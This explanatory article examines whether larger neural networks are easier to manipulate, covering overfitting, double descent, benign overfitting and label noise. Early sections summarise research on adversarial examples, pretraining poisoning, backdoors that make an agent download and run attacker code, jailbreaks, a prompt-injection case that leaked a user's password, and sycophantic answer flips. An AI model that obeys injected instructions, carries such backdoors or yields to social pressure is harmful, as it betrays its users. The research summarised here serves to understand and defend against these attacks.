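# Whether larger neural networks are easier to manipulate

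## What "larger" and "easier to manipulate" mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A network's size usually means its number of parameters, which can reach trillions according to the glossary in *Math for AI safety* (2026). Neural networks sort email, recognise road signs and write computer code, so some people have reasons to make them misbehave. Researchers disagree about whether larger networks are easier or harder to manipulate in this way. Larger networks usually predict better, but they can also store more chance patterns from their training data and respond to more kinds of input.

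### Size, training and overfitting

The parameters are arranged in layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, using its own parameters as the weights, then applies a simple fixed operation and passes the result on. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in each. In the plainest design, a layer of 1,000 units fed by another 1,000 has a million connections, each with its own weight. Doubling the width of both layers quadruples the number of weights between them, while doubling the network's depth only about doubles its total parameter count. Two networks with the same parameter count can therefore differ considerably in depth and width.

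Training starts from random parameters. A program runs the network on some examples, computes an error score (the loss), adjusts every parameter slightly to lower it, and repeats. A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the next stage, post-training, in which developers use further examples and rewards to adapt the base model to its job. Instruction tuning teaches it to do what users ask, and safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

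A network can fit its training examples without finding a pattern in them. The textbook chapter *Generalization* compares two students who prepare from old exam papers. One memorises every answer and scores 100% if the same questions come up again, but may freeze when given new ones. The other has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and scores 90% on both repeated and new questions. Overfitting means memorising the training data at the expense of learning the pattern. Generalisation is accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data. Label noise, meaning wrong or random labels in the training data, makes the difference clear because a network can fit those labels only by memorising them.

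A network's capacity is how much arbitrary data it can fit or store. A network is overparameterised if it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels. Developers try to limit overfitting with regularisation, a loose family of measures. Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss for large parameters. Dropout switches off random units during training, data augmentation adds altered copies of the examples, and early stopping ends training once accuracy on held-out data stops improving.

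Tests of generalisation assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. An attacker breaks that assumption by choosing the input, so a network can score very well on new photographs and still fail on one that someone has altered to fool it. Robustness is a separate property from generalisation. It is how well a model keeps its correct behaviour when someone tries to disturb it.

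### Five kinds of manipulation

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model misread it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, mentions slightly altered stop signs that an image classifier mistook for speed-limit signs.

Exploiting a misleading cue doesn't take that kind of skill. Suppose an employer trains a filter for job applications on past hires, and many of the good ones happened to list a rowing club. The club is a spurious correlation, meaning it goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. An applicant who guesses this could improve their chances by adding a rowing club to their application.

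Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. A firm might post praise for its brand on public forums, hoping that a future model will train on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested this approach. When planted discussions made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a model with 65 million parameters favoured the promoted name 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the same model trained on clean data. Some poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input.

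Hostile prompts manipulate a model after it has been trained. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get around safety training. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) described a case in which a user pasted a link into ChatGPT. The linked page had hidden instructions that led ChatGPT to request a second web address containing a password from the user's earlier chats.

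Finally, an attacker can extract memorised text. For example, someone types the opening of a private email that was in the training data, and the model completes it. This is leakage rather than steering. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish integrity violations, which force a system to misperform in the way the attacker wants, from privacy compromises, which release restricted information. A model that leaks more is not necessarily easier to steer. Leakage is still relevant here because the argument against large networks attributes both problems to their capacity.

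### Four meanings of "easier"

Most experiments report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the behaviour the attacker wants. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) count a success if at least one of 32 tries works, because a deployed model encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Under that rule, an attack with an independent 1% chance of working on each try scores about 27.5%.

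A second measure is how much an attacker needs in order to succeed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) calculates the computing power needed to reach a given success rate. For poisoning, the natural unit is the number of planted documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 were enough to poison models at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

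A model's attack surface, the number of channels through which an attacker can reach it, also matters. A spam filter takes in an email and returns a label. An assistant that browses the web, opens files and runs commands can be attacked through each of those activities, so it could be easier to attack overall even if it resisted better in every one of them.

The last measure is how much harm each successful attack does. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues planted one that made an agent, a model equipped to act on a computer, issue a command to download and run whatever program the attacker had put online. The same success rate would mean far more harm in the second case. Gleave thinks larger models are harder to exploit but more valuable as targets.

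As a rough estimate, if an attacker makes *n* attempts through some channel, each with probability *p* of success and harm *h* if it succeeds, the expected harm through that channel is *n* × *p* × *h*. Total expected harm is the sum across channels. Attacks that take less money or effort invite more attempts, which raises *n*. If a larger model halves *p* and triples *h* while *n* stays the same, expected harm rises by half, even though the model looks safer by success rate.

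### The argument from size

The case that larger networks are easier to manipulate runs as follows.

1. Large networks can fit noise, including wrong labels.
2. They do so despite regularisation.
3. Fitted noise leaves weak points that an attacker can use.
4. Size strengthens a network's reliance on misleading cues.
5. Size brings greater ability, and greater ability opens new channels of attack.
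6. So larger networks are easier to manipulate.

The steps about noise depend on one another. If fitting noise does no damage away from the noisy examples themselves, that part of the argument fails, however much noise the networks fit. The claims about misleading cues and new channels do not depend on these steps and need their own evidence. The conclusion also requires an unlisted premise, that size brings no benefit large enough to outweigh the damage. A person could accept every listed premise and still reject the conclusion, for instance because large networks gain more from adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs paired with their correct answers. The argument also uses "easier" in two senses, since weak points affect the success rate and new channels affect the attack surface.

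Besides this argument, some experiments directly support the view that larger models are easier to manipulate. When Hu and colleagues poisoned three language models with one of their backdoor designs, the backdoor fired in 13.1% of cases at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* (2025) covers 23 small models and reports a "capability curse", in which larger, more capable models were more susceptible to training data with corrupted meaning. The idea behind both results is that a model that learns better also gets better at learning what an attacker has planted.

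The opposite view is that larger networks are harder to manipulate. A network with more parameters than it needs may be able to fit its examples without sharp jumps between them, which small malicious changes exploit. Chen, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, conclude that overparameterised image classifiers are more robust, though they acknowledge that the literature is contradictory. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) concerns models that learn from examples in the prompt. In its synthetic tests, every model under an attack of a given strength needed extra examples to keep its error down, but the number of extra examples fell steadily across five increasing capacities.

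Others think size alone makes little difference. Howe and colleagues found that without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. *RedPhys* (2026) tested attacks on models that interpret physical scenes. Within one family, increasing size from 9 to 122 billion parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 68.9% to 72.8% but lowered attack success only modestly. Whether larger models are easier to manipulate can also depend on the attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models, which score text so that developers can train other models on the scores. Inserting sentences worked better on larger models, but the middle one, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the hardest to attack.

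### Why comparisons of size mislead

Suppose someone attacks a small chat model and a large one and finds that the large one resists better. The result is useful to anyone choosing between those two models, but it is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the large model is also more capable and has probably had more training data and more safety training.

Developers train larger models on more text, often following a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues followed this rule, so their 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both. Hu and colleagues instead trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens with the same share of poison, and attack success rose steeply with size. The two studies also used different attacks, but even with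 identical attacks they would measure different things. The first design tests the effect of building a bigger model in the usual way, with more data, while the second tests the effect of enlarging only the network. The second design still doesn't isolate size completely, because 100 billion tokens is about 167 per parameter for the smallest of the three models and 25 for the largest. When model size changes, an experimenter can hold constant either the total amount of data or the amount per parameter, but not both.

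Post-training can change the answer altogether. The clearest demonstration comes from De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, who studied how often a model drops a correct answer under social pressure. They tested 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on two-option questions where the model already favoured the truth, then added pressure, such as an expert's endorsement of the wrong option. The model's starting margin is

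*S*₀ = log *P*(true answer) − log *P*(false answer).

Pressure shifts the margin by Δ*S*, and the answer flips when *S*₀ + Δ*S* falls below zero. If the margin starts at 2, lowering it by 1.5 leaves the answer unchanged, but lowering it by 3 flips it. A model can therefore flip less often because it starts with a wider margin, even if pressure shifts that margin just as much.

De Marez and colleagues found that the flip rate fell clearly with size among instruction-tuned models but showed no significant trend among base models, so whether size appears to protect a model depends on which kind is tested. Larger base models started with wider margins but were on balance slightly easier to push, and these opposing effects are not visible in the flip rate alone. The tuned version was more robust than the base version in 17 of 23 matched pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters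 or fewer.

Poisoning depends on later training in the same way. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the planted preference was about equally strong in base models of every size. After identical instruction tuning, the 65-million-parameter model kept roughly 40% of the effect, while the 709-million- and 1.3-billion-parameter models kept under 15%.

Ability also complicates the comparison, because a weak model fails even without an attack. The smallest chat model that Howe and colleagues tested, with half a billion parameters, refused only 55.6% of harmful requests before any attack, while the one with 14 billion refused at least 98.1%. Counting the small model's existing failures as successful attacks would make it look easy to manipulate when it was mostly just bad at refusing. Howe and colleagues therefore scored attacks only on cases that a model had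 handled correctly beforehand. A weak model may also look misleadingly safe if it cannot follow an attacker's complicated instructions. Ability is not a stand-in for parameter count either, because recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The choice of model family can remove some of these differences. Howe and colleagues used both Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia gives the cleaner test of size because its ten models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, share one public dataset and a consistent training procedure. Qwen2.5 is stronger, more modern and closer to what people use, but its developers did not release the training data and applied several stages of post-training.

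Even when two models are fairly matched, comparing their robustness requires an attack that works on both. Chen and colleagues point out that the standard algorithms for making adversarial examples can fail on particular networks, for example when the gradients that guide the search stop being informative. The network then looks robust because the search failed. If such failures are more common among larger or smaller networks, they can make robustness appear to change with size when it doesn't.

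## How large networks fit noise and still predict well

The argument from size starts with the claim that large networks can fit noise even when they are regularised. The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on images whose labels they had replaced with random ones.

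### The random-label experiments

Zhang and colleagues used two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. The random labels stayed the same throughout training, so a network could memorise them. On new images, it could do no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% of the time on ImageNet.

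They trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet on CIFAR-10. Both are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. They also trained two multilayer perceptrons, which are plain fully connected networks, and a variant of Inception without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the outputs of each layer during training. The networks had between 24 and 35 parameters per training image. The table gives accuracies in percent, all from runs without data augmentation. The runs on random labels also had no weight decay.

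| Network | Parameters | Test, true labels, weight decay on | Test, true labels, weight decay off | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 86.03 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 83.00 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 77.36 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
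| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Every network memorised the random labels almost perfectly. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels, and the networks still fitted their labels when the images were replaced with random pixels. Capacity alone is a poor guide to how well a network generalises. The three-layer perceptron has more parameters than Inception and memorises just as well, but after training on true labels, its accuracy on new images is about 33 percentage points lower.

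### What regularisation did and did not do

Zhang and colleagues trained the larger Inception V3 on ImageNet with different combinations of regularisers. The accuracies are again in percent and count only the network's first guess.

| Labels | Data augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | on | on | on | 92.18 | 77.84 |
| True | on | off | off | 92.33 | 72.95 |
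| True | off | off | on | 90.60 | 67.18 |
| True | off | off | off | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Random | off | on | on | 91.18 | 0.09 |
| Random | off | off | on | 87.81 | 0.12 |
| Random | off | off | off | 95.20 | 0.11 |

"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" concludes that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error", the gap between training and test performance. With every regulariser off, Inception V3 still classified 59.80% of new ImageNet pictures correctly, about 600 times the rate of guessing. Networks could also memorise random labels with regularisation on. On CIFAR-10 with weight decay, Inception and the three-layer perceptron still fitted 100% of the random labels, and the one-layer perceptron fitted 99.21%. Inception also fitted 99.93% with random cropping and 99.28% with random flips and rotations,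 though it needed longer training.

This is a weaker claim than saying that regularisation does nothing. The full set of regularisers raised ImageNet test accuracy by 18 points, and augmentation alone raised it by 13. Early stopping could have helped too, since test accuracy in the run with only weight decay peaked at 72.57% before falling to 67.18%. Regularisation also sometimes prevented memorisation, as when AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels. None of the random-label runs on ImageNet used augmentation, and a large enough penalty on the parameters would stop any network from fitting its data. Networks therefore fit noise "despite regularisation" in most of the settings that Zhang and colleagues tried, but this is not a general law.

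### How few weights memorisation needs

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels on *n* distinct points in *d* dimensions. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so for the whole training set

2*n* + *d* = 2 × 50,000 + 3,072 = 103,072.

The smallest network in their CIFAR-10 experiments has almost 12 times as many parameters.

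The construction first places all the images on a line by using the *d* input weights to turn each image into a single number. The weights are chosen so that every image gets a different number. Each of the *n* hidden units has a threshold just below one image's number. A unit outputs zero if an image's number is below the threshold, and the difference between the two if it is above. The leftmost image therefore activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on. The *n* output weights can then be set one at a time from left to right, because each new weight corrects the output for its own image without changing the output for any image to its left.

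Suppose three images have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels to fit are 1, 0 and 1. The first image activates only the first unit, which outputs 0.5, so its weight must be 2 to give a total of 1. For the second image, the first unit contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 and the second unit outputs 0.5, so the second weight must be −6 to bring the total to 0. For the third image, the first two units contribute 5 − 9 = −4 and the third unit outputs 0.5, so the third weight must be 10 to bring the total to 1.

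For CIFAR-10, the labels would be the ten classes coded as numbers. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them. A network built this way would predict badly, because it sorts pictures by an arbitrary number and its output jumps from one picture's label to the next. A deeper version with *k* layers needs only on the order of *n*/*k* units in each layer, so the capacity can come from either width or depth.

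### Double descent

Textbooks traditionally describe test error as a U-shaped curve. As a model gains parameters, the error falls while the model picks up real patterns, then rises as it starts to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve to much larger models and found that the error peaks and then falls again, a pattern they called double descent. The peak is at the interpolation threshold, where a model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly.

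One experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and a two-layer network whose first layer was random and fixed, so training adjusted only the second layer. The network's prediction error peaked when it had 10,000 random features, one per example, and at that size it had no predictive ability. With more features, its error fell below that of any smaller version. An ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits in ten classes, showed a similar curve, with the threshold at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units.

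Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to which solution training selects. At the threshold, the model can barely fit the data, and doing so requires large weights. A larger model can fit the data exactly in many ways, and common training methods seem to favour solutions with a small norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). When the researchers fitted a curve to ten points using 40 random features, the scaled norm was about 695 and the curve was jagged. With 4,000 features, the scaled norm was about 159 and the curve was smoother, although both curves passed through every point.

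Label noise makes the peak more pronounced. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), networks trained on MNIST showed no peak without added noise and a clear one when 10% or 20% of labels were wrong. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed a peak even without added noise. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) measured how sharply the loss changes around the training points. For both clean and mislabelled points, the sharpness was greatest near the threshold and then fell quickly as networks grew. By these measures, networks just large enough to fit the noise handle it worse than smaller or larger ones.

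Double descent is less useful for predicting how today's language models behave. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the effect should disappear under regularisation such as early stopping, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. A language model trained on the usual 20 or so tokens per parameter probably never comes close to fitting its whole training set exactly, even if it memorises individual passages.

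### How noise can hide in weak directions

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy data exactly while still predicting almost as well as possible. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this happens in a linear model, which predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs. If a linear model has more weights than examples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly. The analysis covers the set with the smallest norm, which gradient descent also reaches if every weight starts at zero.

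Take *n* = 100 training examples. Each has one strong input, with variance 1, that determines the true answer. Each also has *p* = 10,000 weak inputs, each with variance 0.0001, that are independent of one another and irrelevant to the answer. Every label includes random noise with standard deviation σ. The smallest-norm solution fits the noise roughly as follows.

1. The model estimates the weight of the strong input from 100 noisy labels. As in ordinary regression, the noise in that estimate adds a squared error of about σ²/100 = 0.01σ² to predictions.
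2. Each label still differs from the estimate by its own noise, and the model uses the weak inputs to make up the difference. The 10,000 weak inputs act as a fingerprint of each example. The model stores a correction along each fingerprint that reproduces that example's noise.
3. A new example has a different fingerprint. Two random fingerprints of 10,000 numbers typically overlap by about 1/√10,000, or 1% of a full match, so each stored correction changes the new prediction by only about 0.01σ.
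4. The 100 small changes have random signs and mostly cancel. Their sum is typically √100 × 0.01σ = 0.1σ, which adds another 0.01σ² of squared error.

Fitting all the noise adds about 0.02σ² to the prediction error, or 2% of the noise variance. About 1% of the strong input's weight also shifts to the weak inputs, which adds almost no error. In general, the noise adds about (1/*n* + *n*/*p*)σ², so with only 1,000 weak inputs it adds 0.11σ². As *p* approaches *n*, the corrections interfere with one another, the approximation fails and the error rises sharply, as it does at the peak of double descent. These results describe average accuracy on random new examples, but an attacker could choose an input that lines up with the stored corrections.

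Bartlett and colleagues proved a general version. Up to constant factors, noise adds σ²(*k*/*n* + *n*/*R*) to the error on new data, where *k* is the number of strong directions in the data and *R* is the effective number of weak ones. *R* = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of the weak directions. It equals the number of weak directions when their variances are equal and is smaller when a few dominate. Overfitting is benign only if *k* is much smaller than *n* and *R* is much larger than *n*. The total variance must also be small compared with *n*, or the model fails to recover the signal. They caution that the theorem doesn't apply directly to deep networks. Even very wide networks that behave almost linearly violate its assumption that the data have independent components.

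### Is it still right to prefer simple models?

Statisticians have long preferred simple models because flexible ones can fit chance patterns in the sample. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical analysis, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) examine whether large networks have refuted that preference. They stress that in classical learning theory, simplicity is a property of a model class, meaning all the functions that a given design can produce, and that a class is simple if its capacity is low. The central theorem is that if a class has finite capacity, then with enough data, training error is probably close to true error for every function in the class at once, whatever the source of the data. Simpler classes need less data for this.

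Large networks trained on images with random labels reached nearly perfect training accuracy, though they failed on new images. This is strong evidence against one possible defense of the theory, that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of what a large network can represent. If the functions training can reach formed a simple class, the networks would have failed on the training images too.

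Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the theorem still holds but does not cover these networks. The theorem gives simple classes a guarantee that is valid for any source of data, but it doesn't imply that a complex class must predict badly on the particular data people care about. For the argument from size, this means that a high parameter count removes the guarantee but doesn't necessarily make predictions worse.

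They criticise the newer explanations, in which training picks the simplest of the many functions that fit the data exactly. Simplicity here is a property of a single function, such as a small norm or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links this kind of simplicity to generalisation as broadly as the classical theorem does for classes of functions. A function's simplicity also depends on how one describes it. The family of curves sin(α*x*), for example, has only one parameter, yet its capacity is infinite by the standard measure. Zhang and colleagues had already found that a smaller norm does not always mean lower test error. When they preprocessed MNIST images before fitting a simple model, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390 while test error halved, from 1.2% to 0.6%.

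*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) defends the simplicity explanation on the grounds that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible and that formal error bounds can track double descent. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that bounds based on compression are tight only if the functions that fit real data are compressible, which is an assumption about the data. The linear example supports their point. The smallest-norm rule works there because the answer depends on the strong input. If the answer depended on one of the weak inputs instead, the rule would still fit every training label but recover only about 1% of the true weight.

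### When overfitting stops being benign

Fitting noise often does some lasting harm. Researchers call overfitting tempered when it leaves a limited error that more data doesn't remove, and catastrophic when it ruins prediction. A simple tempered method gives each new point the label of its nearest training example. If 10% of the training labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, about 10% of its predictions will be wrong, however much data it has. According to *Deep lifts* (2026), experiments typically find tempered overfitting in models that fit noisy labels exactly. Zhang and colleagues' results match this pattern. Test error rose steadily towards 90% as they randomised more of the CIFAR-10 labels, although part of that rise came from having fewer correct labels to learn from.

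Whether a network can fit noise and still predict well depends heavily on the number of input dimensions. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, studied functions that fit noisy data exactly and are close to the smoothest that do. They proved that, for a range of smoothness measures, if the number of dimensions is fixed, the excess error stays above a positive constant as the data grow. A smooth function cannot jump back to the right value right beside a mislabelled point, so it is wrong in a small zone around that point. More data make these zones smaller but more numerous, and their total area stays about the same. Very high dimensions leave more room to isolate the errors. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a proof that some two-layer networks overfit benignly when the dimension exceeds roughly *n*² log *n*, where *n* is the number of training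 examples. For 1,000 examples that is about 7 million dimensions, ignoring constants.

Real image classifiers can do better than such results suggest. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 7,000 images, of which 1,400 were cars with random labels. Smaller and shallower networks got worse at classifying new cats and dogs late in training, as they fitted the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional networks did best after they had fitted every car, so stopping them early brought no visible gain. The pattern was the same when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead. These experiments compare early and late points in training, so they don't show whether the networks would have done better with clean labels.

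Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also solved a simplified mathematical model in which the effect of fitting noise depends on the balance between a component that learns the shared rule and one that can memorise individual labels. If the rule-learning component is too dominant, fitting the noise distorts the rule, and stopping training early helps. At one setting of the balance, stopping early helped only when more than about 26% of labels were random, and the gains they plotted were a few tenths of a percentage point. They do not explain how large networks come to have a favourable balance.

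Overfitting is much more harmful in diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from pictures. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) combined a solvable model with experiments on small photographs of faces, using networks with about 29,000 to 240 million parameters. Without regularisation, error on new images followed a double descent, but levelled off after the peak at a value above its first minimum. The training task causes this, because a diffusion model sees each training picture under many patterns of noise, about 2,000 in typical runs, and the function that best solves the task turns noisy pictures back into training pictures. The same tendency of training that helps a large classifier therefore pushes a large diffusion model towards copying its training pictures. Size still helped with suitable regularisation.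 Large models outperformed unregularised models of any size when trained with early stopping in the experiments, or with a penalty on the weights in the theory.

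## Whether fitting noise makes a network easier to fool

A network that fits a wrong label exactly gives a wrong answer at that training point. This hardly affects ordinary accuracy, because new inputs almost never coincide with training points. But an attacker can move a correctly classified input onto a nearby mislabelled point. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case, a classifier that is right everywhere except at its mislabelled training examples. Its error on new data is zero, yet an attacker can fool it on every input close enough to be moved onto one of those examples.

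### How likely a wrong label is to be within reach

Suppose a fraction η of the training labels is wrong at random. Take one test input, and let μ be the probability that a random training example falls within the attacker's reach of it. Suppose also that everything within reach truly belongs to the same class. Each training example then has probability ημ of being both within reach and mislabelled. With *n* independent examples, the chance that at least one mislabelled example is within reach is

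1 − (1 − ημ)^*n*.

If η = 0.01 and μ = 0.0001, ημ is one in a million. The chance is about 1% with 10,000 training examples, 10% with 100,000 and 63% with 1,000,000. More data of this quality therefore gives an attacker more opportunities against a network that fits every label, even though more data usually improves predictions.

This formula does not include the number of parameters. It applies to any classifier that fits its training labels exactly, including one that copies the label of the nearest training example and has no trained parameters. Size matters here only because a network needs enough capacity to fit the wrong labels in its training data.

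Sanyal and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for data that fall into clusters. In an example with 100 equally common clusters, each cluster contains a single class and is small enough for the attacker to move an input anywhere within it. If 1% of labels are wrong, about 76,000 training examples are enough to put at least one wrong label in every cluster with 95% probability. If a classifier fits all the labels, an attacker could then fool it on every input. With that many examples, each cluster has an average of 7.6 wrong labels, so the chance that a given cluster has none is about e^−7.6, or 0.0005. The chance that any of the 100 clusters has none is therefore at most about 5%.

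### Why the formula explains little about images

A μ of 0.0001 is far too high for most image data. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a unit cube, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1 in either direction. The attacker can then reach a fifth of the range in each coordinate, so μ = 0.2^*d* in *d* dimensions. That is 4% in two dimensions, about one in 10 million in ten, and about 10^−548 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Real images fill only a small part of the cube, which makes μ larger than this, but probably still far below 0.0001.

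*A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) drops the assumption about clusters. Its theorem depends on *N*, the number of balls with half the attacker's radius needed to cover the region containing the data. If there are at least (8*N*/η) log(2*N*/δ) training examples, then with probability 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the noisy labels can be fooled on at least a quarter of inputs. But *N* grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. By the paper's rough estimate, the theorem would need 10^784 training examples to apply to MNIST, while the harm already appears in experiments with 50,000.

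Assuming that images vary in only a few dimensions does not make the theorem match the experimental results. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, 10% label noise with a perturbation of 0.004 did about as much damage as 70% noise with a perturbation of 0.001. The theorem could explain this only if CIFAR-10 images varied in fewer than two dimensions.

A better proof could not close this gap either, unless it assumed more about the data or the classifier. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a case in which the data is spread over a high-dimensional sphere and some classifier fits every wrong label yet remains almost completely robust. This holds for up to 1.01^*d* training examples, where *d* is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 dimensions, that is about 19 trillion examples. The points are so far apart that an attacker can hardly ever reach a mislabelled one.

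In real networks, the damage must therefore extend beyond the mislabelled points. Paleka and Sanyal attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of a design and its training method to favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. In their example, all the data lie along a horizontal line in a plane. One type of classifier fits each wrong label with a tiny interval on the line, so only the closest inputs are vulnerable. Another type fits it with a T-shaped region whose stem touches the line at the mislabelled point and whose wide head sits just above the line. This classifier is also right almost everywhere on the line, but an attacker can push any input under the head upwards into the wrong region. Only about 1/η training examples, enough to include roughly one wrong label, are needed to make a substantial share of inputs vulnerable.

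With images, the upward push would be a change that ordinary pictures never show, so the training data do little to control how the network responds to it. The T shapes illustrate what networks might do. Paleka and Sanyal only conjecture that label noise must make networks with one hidden layer vulnerable at realistic sample sizes. In their conjecture, the number of examples needed can grow with the number of hidden units, so even a proof would not show that larger networks are more fragile.

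### What happens when networks fit wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues first tested the mechanism on an artificial task. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, and flipped some of the labels. They trained a network with four fully connected layers and attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes an image in many small steps that each raise the network's loss, while keeping the total change within a limit.

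When the pixel noise was weak, the examples in each class were nearly identical, so the network could not memorise the flipped labels. Both its ordinary error and its error under attack stayed low. With stronger pixel noise, the network could tell the examples apart and fitted every label. At the highest noise level, ordinary error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates while error under attack rose considerably. Most of the successful adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training points of the opposite class in the network's last hidden layer, as the mechanism predicts.

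The pattern was similar on the full MNIST dataset. As the researchers randomised more labels, a convolutional network's error under attack jumped, while its ordinary error grew much more slowly. A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy could easily miss the increased vulnerability to attack.

These experiments used random label errors, but human errors do less harm. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had labelled by majority vote, with about 9% and 40% of labels wrong, respectively. On both datasets, random errors at the same rate made networks more vulnerable than the human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. People tend to mislabel unusual pictures, which have few ordinary pictures near them for an attacker to exploit, whereas random errors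 are just as likely to fall among typical pictures.

Random labelling errors are close to the worst case. Paleka and Sanyal proved that, with twice the attack radius and somewhat more training data, random errors can create at least half as much vulnerability as wrong labels placed by an adversary. Experiments with random labels may therefore overstate the risk from ordinary labelling mistakes.

Cleaning the labels would not make networks robust, however. Sanyal and colleagues found that networks are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone can explain. They also attribute the vulnerability to standard training, which tends to produce simple boundaries between classes that can run too close to the data. When they trained a network on the detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then merged its answers into broader categories, it resisted attacks better than a network trained on the broad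 categories. Another possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so that changing one disturbs others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) showed in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable.

### When benign overfitting is harmful

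Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that a model can overfit benignly and still be extremely vulnerable to attack, even when the true function is robust. They studied the linear model whose weight vector has the smallest norm (length), and measured its adversarial risk, the expected squared error when an attacker can shift each input by a distance of up to α. The most damaging shift changes the prediction by α times the norm. Adversarial risk is therefore at least the ordinary risk plus α² times the squared norm, and at most twice that sum.

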